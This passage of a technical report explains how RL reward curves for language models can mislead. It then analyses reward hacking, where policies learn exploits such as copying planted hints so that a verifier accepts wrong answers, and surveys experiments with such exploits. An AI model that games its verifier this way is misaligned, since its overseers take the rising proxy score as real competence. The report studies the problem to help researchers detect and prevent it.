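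A correctness score can also rise because a model's formatting improves. One of the starting models in this study calculated that a woman earns $18 a day from selling eggs, but gave its final answer as "1}", which the checker parsed as 1. After training, the model wrote 18. This made its output more useful but didn't reflect better arithmetic.

Penalties have a similar effect. If 30 percent of rollouts run too long and lose 0.5 each, the curve is 0.15 lower than it would be without the penalty. The policy can recover that 0.15 just by stopping sooner.

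The KL penalty changes the reward curve if the program subtracts it from the reward before logging, as some PPO programs do. GRPO normally puts the penalty in the training objective instead, where it doesn't affect the plotted reward. Suppose the verifier's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while the KL divergence grows from 0 to 5. With a weight of 0.04, the penalty grows to 0.20, so the reward after subtraction stays at 0.50. The same run would have a flat curve in a program that logs the reward after subtracting the penalty and a rising curve in one that logs it before.

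### Which prompts the mean covers

Filtering can hide progress completely. Suppose the policy never solves 20 percent of the prompts, solves another 40 percent half the time and always solves the remaining 40 percent. The mean reward is 0.6. Training then brings half of the middle set of prompts to full success, and the mean rises to 0.7. A program that drops groups of answers with identical scores before averaging keeps only prompts the policy solves half the time, so it logs 0.5 both before and after. With rewards of 0 and 1 and eight answers per group, every group the filter keeps has between one and seven right answers, so the filtered mean always lies between 0.125 and 0.875, even if the policy is almost perfect.

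Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested a stronger filter, which removed a prompt for the rest of the run once the policy had solved it in at least 90 percent of its attempts. The filter raised the level that the policy eventually reached on held-out problems. It also leaves the harder prompts in the training batches, so the mean training reward can fall while the policy improves. The team therefore drew its curves from 1,000 held-out prompts, sampling 16 answers to each every 100 steps.

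Curricula, which move from easy problems to hard ones during a run, distort the training mean even more. Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines two to five given numbers to reach a target. Puzzles with more numbers are harder. Under the study's fixed schedule, 86 percent of the prompts have two numbers at the first step, and 86 percent have five at the last. The resulting policies solved 73 percent of the two-number puzzles and 10 percent of the five-number ones. The same policies would average about 0.68 on the first step's mixture of prompts and about 0.11 on the last step's. A training curve from this schedule is very little use for comparison with one from a run that draws all difficulties equally often, unless both policies also answer a common set of test puzzles.

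Repeated prompts can raise the reward curve. With 48 prompts per step, as in most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a run goes through about 52,000 training prompts in roughly 1,100 steps and then repeats them. If a policy memorises the answers to a tenth of its prompts, and its success rate on those goes from 0.4 to 1, the mean reward rises by 0.06, even if its success rate on new problems hasn't changed.

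### Noise and smoothing

A batch contains less information than its number of answers suggests. Take 64 prompts with eight answers each, where the policy has a success rate of 0.1 on half of all prompts and 0.9 on the other half. The success rates have a variance of 0.16 across prompts, and each single answer adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The standard error of the batch mean is

√( (0.16 + 0.09/8) / 64 ) = 0.052

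For 512 independent answers, each to its own prompt, the standard deviation of the mean reward would be √(0.25/512) = 0.022. This batch's mean is only as precise as one from about 93 independent answers. The difference in mean reward between two steps has a standard deviation of about 0.07, even if the policy hasn't changed between them.

Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of eight would still leave a standard error of 0.050, because most of the error comes from which prompts happen to enter the batch. Reusing the same 64 prompts at every measurement removes that part and, with eight answers each, reduces the error to 0.013. For a fixed set of 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each, like the one Khatri and colleagues used, the error with this mixture of difficulties would be about 0.002. That figure covers only the randomness of the answers, so a different set of 1,000 prompts could still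 give a somewhat different reward level.

Most published curves are smoothed, which makes them easier to read but changes their shape. A common method is a moving average that gives each new value a fixed weight and the previous average the remaining weight. Suppose the reward jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 in a single step and stays there. With a weight of 0.01, the smoothed curve is at 0.56 after 50 steps and 0.65 after 100. With a weight of 0.05, it is at 0.77 after 50 steps. Learning can therefore look much faster in one plot than in another plot of the same run, and heavy smoothing can hide a short collapse altogether.

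The shaded band around a smoothed curve can also be misread as the spread between repeated runs. In the plots by Kulkarni and colleagues, it is the standard deviation of the reward over recent steps of the same run, so it doesn't show how the reward would differ with another seed.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for simulated customer service in a single run and estimated the values on its curves by eye from dashboard screenshots. The validation reward rose from about 0.25 to about 0.44. Another trace had the label "critic-style score", although the run had no critic (PPO's value function). Cheng and colleagues point out that the curves cannot isolate the effect of GRPO without several seeds, a baseline and the logged numbers. They conclude only that the rise is consistent with the agent learning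 something.

### Steps, samples and compute

The amount of work in a training step varies between methods. Suppose method X reaches a reward of 0.5 after 100 steps and method Y after 250, but X replaces uninformative groups and generates 3.5 times as many rollouts per step as Y. X is two and a half times as fast when reward is plotted against steps, but Y is faster when it is plotted against rollouts, because X needs 40% more of them. If X also produces longer answers, its disadvantage in computing time is even larger.

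Other improvements appear only when the horizontal axis is compute. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of running generation and training in parallel. In one, the sampling program finishes a large batch before the training program uses it. In the other, called PipelineRL, the sampling program generates answers continuously and receives new weights after every update. Both reached similar final levels, but PipelineRL took fewer GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mainly because the processors spent less time waiting.

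Computing time is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the hardware and on how well the software uses it. Updates, rollouts, generated tokens and GPU-hours measure different things, and a paper can easily report all of them. Pant and colleagues gave each method the same number of training rollouts, but in one representative set of runs, plain GRPO took 10.8 hours, the fixed curriculum 11.5 and an adaptive curriculum 12.9. The adaptive version also has to pause every 100 steps to test the policy on 400 puzzles.

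The way a team divides its compute can favour one method even when the total is the same. *IsoCompute Playbook* splits the sampling budget into rollouts per problem, problems per batch and the number of updates. The best number of rollouts per problem increases with the budget and then levels off, so a number that suits a short run may be too small for a long one. However, Khatri and colleagues saw hardly any effect when they varied rollouts per problem between 8 and 32 and kept the total batch size the same. They note that clearer differences might appear with much larger batches.

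A comparison is fairer if each method gets the same number of trial runs to find its own settings, rather than the same settings, because changes to GRPO often alter the size of the updates. Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO, which caps the probability ratio but keeps every token in the update, was much less sensitive to its clipping setting than DAPO. A carefully tuned DAPO could reach a similar final level. A comparison without tuning would partly measure which method is easier to set up, which is useful to know but is a different result.

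### Early lead and final level

A method that leads early may still end up behind. To estimate where a run is heading, Khatri and colleagues plot accuracy on held-out problems against GPU-hours and fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting accuracy. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises. In the following invented example, two methods start at 0.20 with B = 1.5.

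| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.55, midpoint 1,000 hours | Ceiling 0.61, midpoint 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.459 | 0.345 |
| 8,000 | 0.535 | 0.533 |
| 16,000 | 0.545 | 0.579 |

A team that stopped after 2,000 hours would choose the method with the lower ceiling, by a wide margin. Khatri and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. Using larger batches and raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens each slowed early progress but led to a higher final level.

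The team tested how far ahead the fit can predict. For an eight-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended the run to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the run up to 45,000. In both cases the later measurements lay close to the predicted curve. This supports extrapolating a stable run to two or three times the compute used for the fit.

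The fit needs data from far enough into the run. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. There is also a mathematical reason why early data say little about the ceiling. While C is far below C_mid, the gain is approximately

(A − R₀) · (C / C_mid)^B

If B is 1.5, a run with twice the total gain of another and a midpoint 1.59 times as late will start out almost the same. The two reward curves separate only once one of them begins to bend.

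Three repeated runs of the team's final method gave an error margin of about 0.02 for the ceiling, and some of the effects in the study are much larger. In an early version of the method, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team switched the calculations in the model's last layer to 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. Undoing that change in the final version, with the same model, made little difference. DAPO's loss function also gave much worse final results than CISPO's in the early tests, but it reached a similar ceiling in the final method. A gap between two curves may thus depend as much on the rest of the set-up as on the change named in the legend.

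The sigmoid can only rise, so it can't predict a collapse. Some early variants became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a good fit up to that point would not have predicted it. The formula also assumes that the model and the training data stay the same, and it describes only the quantity it is fitted to. With small batches, accuracy on held-out prompts from the training dataset kept improving after scores on outside benchmarks stalled. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, A is the ceiling for accepted answers, which may be higher than the ceiling for correct ones.

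### Differences between seeds

The Countdown study shows how much results can depend on chance. Pant and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,600 steps, using four seeds for each of three methods. The adaptive curriculum moves on to harder puzzles faster when the policy is ahead of schedule and returns to easier ones when its performance on them drops. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four difficulty levels.

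| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 26.4 | 21.6 |
| Fixed curriculum | 44.5 | 41.9 | 19.2 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 11.4 |
| Adaptive curriculum | 45.8 | 58.9 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 42.4 | 14.0 |

A reader who saw only seed 42 would conclude that the curricula hardly matter, while one who saw only seed 1 would conclude that the adaptive curriculum is five times as good as plain GRPO. GRPO's mean of 26.4 doesn't describe any of its runs, because two worked and two collapsed. If half of all GRPO runs on this task collapse, a team that trains with two seeds has a one-in-four chance of seeing no collapse.

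The adaptive curriculum beat the fixed one on all four seeds, by 7.5 points on average. This is encouraging, but if the two were equally good, the adaptive one would still win on all four seeds one time in sixteen. The differences range from 1.3 to 17.0 points, and a standard paired test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so Pant and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. They also used seed 42 to set up the adaptive curriculum, so that seed is not an independent test. Plain GRPO had no comparable tuning. The most convincing result is that neither curriculum fell to 7.7 percent on the two seeds where GRPO did, although four seeds are too few to say how often this would happen.

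Adding more test questions can't replace running more seeds. Each of these accuracies comes from 1,000 puzzles, so its sampling error is at most 1.6 points, but runs of the same method differ by up to 39 points. Confidence intervals that reflect only the choice of test questions would be misleadingly narrow, because they would leave out nearly all of the uncertainty about the method.

### When the best curve and the best policy belong to different methods

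Kulkarni and colleagues compared GRPO, DAPO and batch-normalised GRPO, which scales the advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group. They used the same starting model, reward, rollout budget and settings for all three, which removes many of the problems above. DAPO's reward rose fastest and reached about 0.9 by step 100. Batch-normalised GRPO came close to the maximum by step 200. Plain GRPO stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 from step 100 to step 350, then jumped after step 400 and approached 0.9.

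DAPO had the fastest start but the lowest accuracy on the test questions, at 93.21 percent, compared with 97.17 percent for plain GRPO and 98.56 percent for batch-normalised GRPO. The plot shows only the first 500 of the 1,000 training steps. The program may also have dropped uniform groups before computing the mean, which would keep DAPO's curve below 1 however good the policy became.

The scores for DAPO and batch-normalised GRPO correspond to 714 and 755 right answers out of 766, a gap too large to come from the choice of test questions. No whole number of right answers out of 766 gives plain GRPO's 97.17 percent, so the team may have evaluated it differently, for instance by averaging several passes. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that DAPO settles on a strategy too quickly and therefore handles some kinds of question badly. The results on questions that need three tool calls give this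 some support, since DAPO got 57 out of 75 right and batch-normalised GRPO got all of them. On questions that need six calls, DAPO's 70 percent and batch-normalised GRPO's 90 percent amount to seven and nine right answers. All of these results seem to rest on one run per method, and given the Countdown results, a five-point gap between single runs is weak evidence about the methods.

The study's main claim is about the reward, so it doesn't depend on which of the three curves is highest. All three methods exceeded 90 percent with the ten-point reward, while a reward for only format and the right final answer led to 66 percent.

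A second example is less well controlled. In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on graduate-level wireless communication problems with GRPO, GSPO and GMPO. GMPO combines an answer's token ratios by a geometric mean but clips each ratio separately. When training started directly from the base model, GSPO and GMPO had steeper and smoother reward curves than GRPO, and GMPO ended with the highest reward. Test accuracy was 34.50 percent for GRPO, 34.88 for GSPO and 34.63 for GMPO, or 276, 279 and 277 correct answers out of 800. These differences are too small to favor any of the three methods.

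The three runs differed in their KL penalty as well as their method. The penalty had a weight of 0.01 in GRPO and 0.001 in GMPO, and GSPO had none. A stronger penalty could by itself make a curve rise more slowly. The reward gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the required box and nothing for an answer without a box, so part of the early rise may come from formatting. In the test, GRPO's answers averaged 668 tokens and GSPO's 279. Training allowed 768 tokens, so GRPO probably lost more reward to answers that were cut off. The curves extend to 2,000 steps, but the listed settings specify 1,000, so it is unclear which point on the curves corresponds to the tested models.

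When Sun trained the model on worked solutions before reinforcement fine-tuning, the accuracies differed more. GRPO reached 34.38 percent, GSPO 37.75 and GMPO 39.12. This time GMPO had both the highest reward and the highest accuracy. It answered 38 more questions correctly than GRPO, a difference of roughly twice the standard error. This suggests a real advantage, but Sun reports no repeated runs, and the settings differed in the same ways as before.

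### A decline that may or may not be reward hacking

*ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write short search programs that combine database filters with similarity searches over text and images. On a set of shopping queries, GRPO peaked at 0.809 at step 300 and DAPO at 0.808 at step 420. GRPO declined after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200, while DAPO stayed level. The paper describes the decline as consistent with reward hacking, in which valid programs exploit loopholes in the reward.

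Judging this explanation requires knowing which quantity fell. The training reward in this study is the sum of four parts, each worth up to one point: valid format, a program that runs, a correct first result and a short program. The peaks of 0.809 and 0.808 exactly match the final scores for Hit@1, the share of test queries whose first result is correct. The curves therefore appear to track accuracy on test queries rather than the training reward.

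A fall in Hit@1 shows that the policy got worse at finding the right product, but not whether it was still earning a high reward. Reward hacking would be a good explanation if the training reward stayed level or rose while Hit@1 fell, but instability would be more likely if both fell. At the peak, about 99.7 percent of GRPO's programs already ran, so the policy could gain almost nothing more for format or execution. To gain reward by giving up right results, it would have needed enough extra points for shorter programs, or some way to make the reward count wrong results as right. The separate parts of the reward over the course of the run would settle the question, but You et al. don't report them.

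The comparison between the two methods depends on which checkpoints are used. At their peaks, they differ by 0.001, or three queries out of 3,000. GRPO reached its peak in fewer steps, and a team that saves checkpoints and picks the best one would lose nothing by using it. On this evidence, DAPO is the better choice for a team that trains for a fixed 1,200 steps and keeps the last checkpoint. On a second set of queries, about emails, both methods improved smoothly and ended at nearly the same level (0.906 for GRPO and 0.909 for DAPO).

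We do not know how much another seed would change this. You and colleagues give confidence intervals of about ±0.014, which reflect the choice of test queries. They argue that the improvement of 12.9 points over the model before reinforcement fine-tuning is four to five times the typical variation between seeds. But GRPO's standard deviation of 21.6 points on Countdown suggests that there is no typical value to rely on. The agreement between two algorithms makes the overall improvement more credible, but the late decline occurred in a single GRPO run and could be specific to that run.

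The paper's explanation for DAPO's stability, that asymmetric clipping limits the size of positive updates, also has a problem. DAPO's upper bound was 1.28 and GRPO's was 1.20, so DAPO allowed larger increases in a token's probability. Its clipping was tighter only for decreases, with a lower bound of 0.90 compared with GRPO's 0.80. If clipping explains the difference in stability, the lower bound is the more likely reason. A GRPO run with only that bound changed could test this.

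## Why the same curve can mean learning or exploitation

Two runs can match in every condition discussed above and produce the same reward curve, while one policy learns to solve problems and the other learns to get wrong answers accepted. This can happen because an accepted wrong answer adds as much to the mean reward as an accepted correct one. We can use the verifier's error rates to calculate how far apart two such policies can be, and a simple model of training to explain what pushes a run one way or the other.

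### Two ways to raise the mean reward

Let a be the policy's true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and n the share of right answers that it rejects. Right answers contribute (1 − n)·a to the mean reward and wrong answers contribute f·(1 − a). Together they give the relation from the start of the report:

mean reward = f + (1 − f − n) · a

If f and n are fixed, the reward follows accuracy. But the policy's answers change during training, and f and n can change with them. The table shows two ways the mean reward can rise from 0.42 to 0.74.

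| | Start | After learning | After exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (a) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Right answers rejected (n) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward from right answers | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Reward from wrong answers | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Mean reward | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

After learning, 97 percent of the accepted answers are right, compared with about half after exploitation. If f rose to 0.70, accuracy could drop to 0.20 with the same final reward.

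The reward also rises when n falls. If a verifier at first rejects half of the right answers because of their format, a policy with 40 percent accuracy gets a reward of 0.26. Once the policy has learned the format and n has fallen to 0.10, it gets 0.42 without solving any more problems. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that answered in Chinese because the verifier rejected English.

Error rates measured before training aren't enough to distinguish learning from exploitation, since they apply to the starting model's answers. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of answers. In one study they cite, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. If the verifier accepted every right answer, that drop alone would raise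 the mean reward of a policy with 40 percent accuracy from 0.59 to 0.90. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about how fast f rises during a run.

### The proxy gap and its units

An obvious way to summarise the problem is to subtract the true reward from the proxy reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls this difference the signed proxy gap. In the table, this gap is 0.02 at the start, −0.06 after learning and 0.34 after exploitation.

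The gap between the two rewards is meaningful only if both use the same scale. If a judge scores from 1 to 10 and the true reward is the share of correct answers, the difference between them has no useful meaning. The gap also depends on where the scale starts. If a developer adds 0.2 points to the training reward for every answer, the gap grows by 0.2, but the advantages stay the same because the group mean also rises by 0.2. Wahi makes the same point about picking the best of several sampled answers, where adding a constant to every score can't change which one wins.

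Wahi therefore also suggests reporting how much the gap has changed since the base model. This removes a constant offset but not a difference in scale. In the table, the change is −0.08 with learning and +0.32 with exploitation. The small negative change occurs because a more accurate policy produces more right answers for the verifier to wrongly reject and fewer wrong ones for it to wrongly accept, not because the policy is more honest. Neither version of the gap replaces the two underlying numbers, which Wahi recommends reporting separately.

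A proxy reward that rises while the true reward falls is a clear warning sign, but Wahi points out that reward hacking can occur without this pattern. A policy can exploit the reward from the beginning, or gain proxy reward while its true performance stays flat, as in the last column of the table.

### How training selects between kinds of answer

The accounting above does not explain why a run would take one route and not the other. For that, sort the possible answers to a prompt into kinds, for instance right answers, exploits that the verifier accepts, and wrong answers that it rejects. Let p_i be the share of kind i, r_i its proxy reward and r̄ the mean proxy reward. In an idealised version of training, the shares change according to

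dp_i/dt = p_i · (r_i − r̄)

A kind of answer becomes more common if it receives more reward than average and less common if it receives less. Its growth is also proportional to its current share, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. Biologists use this formula, the replicator equation, to describe competition between types in a population. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some reinforcement learning methods in the family that includes PPO and GRPO take the same form.

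The slope of the reward curve follows in one line. Since r̄ is the sum of p_i·r_i,

dr̄/dt = Σ r_i · p_i · (r_i − r̄) = Σ p_i · r_i² − r̄² = Var(r)

The proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its own variance. Now let s_i be the true reward of kind i and s̄ its mean. The same steps give

ds̄/dt = Σ s_i · p_i · (r_i − r̄) = Σ p_i · s_i · r_i − s̄ · r̄ = Cov(s, r)

In this model, the proxy reward changes at a rate equal to its variance, which is never negative, so the proxy curve can't fall. The true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy, which is positive if answers with a higher proxy reward also tend to be better. If the covariance is negative, the true reward falls while the proxy rises. With many prompts, the variance and covariance are computed across answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts, because the baseline removes differences between prompts.

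In two hypothetical runs, right answers and exploits both earn 1 and all other answers earn 0. Run A starts with 30 percent right answers and 5 percent exploits. Run B starts with 5 percent right answers and 30 percent exploits. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | Proxy reward in both runs | Right answers in run A | Right answers in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.59 | 51% | 8% |
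| 2 | 0.80 | 69% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 83% | 14% |
| End | 1.00 | 86% | 14% |

The two runs have identical reward curves. At the start, the reward has a variance of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23 in both, but its covariance with correctness is 0.195 in run A and only 0.033 in run B. Right answers and exploits earn the same reward, so they grow at the same relative rate, and the ratio of right answers to exploits stays at six to one in run A and one to six in run B. Run A therefore ends with 0.30/0.35 = 86 percent right answers and run B with 14 percent. Accuracy improves in both runs, so even a rise in held-out accuracy would not rule out exploits.

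A small difference in reward greatly changes the outcome. Suppose the verifier rejects a fifth of correct answers at random, so a correct answer earns 0.8 on average, while an exploit still earns 1. Training starts from the same shares as run A and proceeds as follows.

| Time | Proxy reward | Right answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 59% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 69% | 25% |
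| 10 | 0.91 | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 0.98 | 10% | 90% |

The share of right answers grows until the mean reward passes 0.8, when the covariance turns negative and accuracy starts to fall. Until then, right answers and exploits increase together, because both replace answers that earn nothing. Afterwards, exploits can only increase at the expense of right answers. The proxy curve has no kink at this point. Its final rise from 0.80 to 0.98 looks like the slow last gains of a healthy run, while accuracy drops from 69 to 10 percent.

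### Traits that spread because they go along with reward

The covariance rule applies to any property of an answer, such as its length, its language or whether it mentions the grader. If a share q of the answers has the property, that share changes at a rate of q·(1 − q) times the difference in mean reward between answers with and without it. Suppose 10 percent of answers mention the grader and earn 0.7 on average, while the others earn 0.5. The share then grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. It grows even if mentioning the grader doesn't cause the higher reward, as long as the two occur together.

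Researchers have begun to measure such pressures in language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to find the pressures that spread unwanted traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing the traits.

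*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes a policy more likely to reason about the reward itself. The model divides rollouts into those that reason explicitly about how to get reward and those that just do the task. Unlike in the replicator equation, each approach also improves with practice, and what the policy learns in one environment partly carries over to others. In a single environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it works better at the start and the direct approach does not catch up quickly, or if it improves much faster. In the model's simulations, it can become dominant from a lower starting share when there are more environments. Either approach can in principle reach full reward, so a high final reward would not show which one dominates.

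The essay calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including the strict division into two classes and the rule that practice at one approach never helps the other. It proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can set the starting shares and differences in skill.

### What real training adds

The replicator equation follows the whole distribution of answers, but a real training step uses a limited sample. An exploit that makes up 0.1 percent of answers grows steadily in the equation, but a step with 512 independent rollouts has only a 40 percent chance of including it. The step at which hacking begins can therefore differ between seeds by chance alone.

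When a run makes several updates per batch, clipping slows the growth of rare tokens, which delays rare exploits and rare good ideas alike. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the speed. In the model, the proxy reward then rises at a rate equal to its standard deviation instead of its variance, and the covariance is also divided by that standard deviation. On a single prompt, the policy therefore passes through the same states at a different pace.

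A KL penalty can stop the process partway. With a penalty of weight β, the model settles where an unpenalized run would be at time 1/β. In the example where right answers earn 0.8, a weight of 0.25 would hold the policy near its best accuracy of 69 percent, while a weight of 0.04 would let accuracy fall to about 4 percent. A developer could not choose between these weights from the proxy curve alone, because the proxy is higher with the weaker penalty. If right answers and exploits earn the same reward, the penalty does not change the ratio of their probabilities.

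The way training changes the weights matters more. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number that sets how likely each kind of answer is, and training follows the ordinary gradient of the expected reward. When two kinds earn the same reward, the gradient raises the number for the more common one faster, so its share grows relative to the other's. In run A, right answers would make up about 98 percent of all answers by the time the verifier accepted 99 percent. In run B, right answers would rise from 5 to about 6 percent and then fall to 1.4 percent. The two reward curves would still be identical, but accuracy would now decline in run B even though right answers and exploits earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how a model's starting point affects the result of training, calls dynamics of this sort "rich-get-richer".

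All of a language model's answers depend on the same weights, so an update that reinforces a right answer can also make an exploit more likely.

### An experiment with equal pay for right answers and exploits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this effect of shared weights and test it on a language model. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means rewards from automatic checks.) Their theory assumes that training follows the exact gradient, that the verifier stays the same and that it never rejects a right answer. Let P be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits, so accuracy is P·(1 − q). Accuracy falls whenever

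P · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of P)

For example, suppose that in one training step the share of answers the verifier accepts, P, rises from 0.80 to 0.81, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Accuracy then falls from 0.400 to 0.397, even though the verifier accepts more answers.

The harder problem is to say when q grows. For each kind of answer, there is an average direction in which the weights must move to make it more likely. Call these directions s_G for right answers, s_H for exploits and s_N for rejected answers. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows exactly when

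(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0

They call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and if the directions stay the same, it increases as exploits become more common. The first term, which they call leakage, is positive when the change that favours right answers over rejected ones favours exploits even more. If leakage is negative enough, it outweighs the hack bias and q falls. In the simple case with one adjustable number per kind, the condition reduces to q > 0.5, which is why the majority won in both runs above.

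The researchers first simulated small policies that choose from a fixed list of answers. Accuracy fell throughout training when exploits made up half of the accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30 percent, and rose throughout when they made up 10 percent. The proxy reward rose in all three cases. As in the two-run example, the starting mixture determined how accuracy changed, although here a 30 percent share of exploits was enough to cause a decline.

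The team tested a small open language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it would pass. The team first trained the model on 30 percent right answers, 30 percent copied hints and 40 percent rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with five seeds. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers on test prompts, although only 2.2 percent were right.

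The replicator equation would predict about 50 percent right answers from an even start, since right and wrong answers earned the same reward. The extreme result suggests that the weights shared by both kinds of answer strongly favoured copying, probably because copying a hint works the same way on every prompt, while applying the rules takes several steps that can each go wrong. The experiment shows that training with a verifier can move a policy away from right answers even if the verifier never gives wrong ones a higher reward. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the team supplied the exploit in every prompt and taught the model to use it beforehand.

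Moya and colleagues also trained the model with a correction based on audits, which check whether an accepted answer is really right. The correction lowers the probability of the exploits found, but leaves out the part of that change that would, at that moment, affect how fast the acceptance rate grows. The final answers were right 97.2 percent of the time when the team audited every accepted answer, and 95.2 percent when it audited a quarter of them. Since this verifier accepts all right answers, acceptance was at least 97.2 percent with full auditing. The two methods therefore ended within about two points of each other on the proxy reward, even though their accuracy differed by 95 points.

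The team also proves a more general limit by comparing two worlds with the same prompts, model and verifier. Every accepted answer is right in one world, while some are wrong in the other. Nothing in training depends on this difference, so the answers, rewards, gradients and weights follow the same distribution in both. No program can therefore tell the two worlds apart from the training logs alone, however complete they are. The proof allows any accepted answer to be either right or wrong. A person who knows the subject can do better by reading the answers, but only by adding information that the verifier did not supply.

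### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

The exploits described so far were available from the start of training. Whether a verifier's errors become exploits depends on what triggers them. Following a study by Egashira and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi use "random" for errors that depend only on whether the answer is correct, and "systematic" for errors that follow a pattern in the answers. A systematic error that accepts wrong answers becomes exploitable if the policy can produce the pattern often enough for training to reinforce it.

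Random errors weaken the reward signal but don't change its direction as long as right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. If the verifier rejects a fraction n of right answers and accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, right answers earn 1 − n on average and wrong ones earn f, a difference of J = 1 − f − n. In the replicator equation, learning takes 1/J times as long as with a perfect verifier. Flipping 10 percent of all rewards makes J = 0.8 and training 25 percent longer, while flipping 40 percent makes J = 0.2 and training five times as long. At 50 percent, the reward contains no information about correctness. Above 50 percent, wrong answers earn more than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

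Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even though the rewards were reversed for 40 percent of the training questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 percent. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30 percent of the questions, where J is still 0.4. The type of error also matters. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues with J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of incorrect ones, compared with 20.8 without errors.

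Checker errors that the policy can trigger do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, planted errors in the checker for arithmetic tasks. With a correct checker, the policy reached a pass@1 of 85.6 percent. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", pass@1 ended at 0.6 percent. When it instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", pass@1 levelled off at 64.3 percent. An answer can open with "Certainly" and still be right. Once nearly every answer does so, training neither rewards nor punishes accuracy, which may be why the policy kept much of what it had learned.

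A third trigger worked only half the time, and the policy did not exploit it. The replicator equation may explain why. A wrong answer with this trigger earns 0.5 on average, so its probability rises only while the policy's mean reward is below 0.5. Once the policy is good enough at arithmetic to average more than that, the probability falls.

Across these experiments, the loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the starting model produced the trigger and how much more reward the trigger brought. This product is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, p_i·(r_i − r̄), at the start of training. The agreement supports the idealised model on tasks of this kind, although the planted triggers were far simpler than most flaws in real verifiers.

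Egashira and colleagues also tried using a fully trusted checker on some training steps. When they used it every tenth step, runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Delay, plateau, divergence and collapse

Gupta and Joshi classify the outcomes of 16 training studies, mainly by what happens to the true reward. Besides plateau and divergence, they use the terms "delay" and "collapse", consistent with the descriptions in this table.

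| Outcome | Proxy reward | True reward | Counterpart in the idealised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rises more slowly | Rises more slowly to about the same level | Random errors with J above 0 |
| Plateau | Keeps rising | Stalls | Right answers and exploits earn the same |
| Divergence | Keeps rising | Falls | Exploits earn more than right answers |
| Collapse | Often stays high | Falls sharply and does not recover | Exploits replace nearly all right answers |

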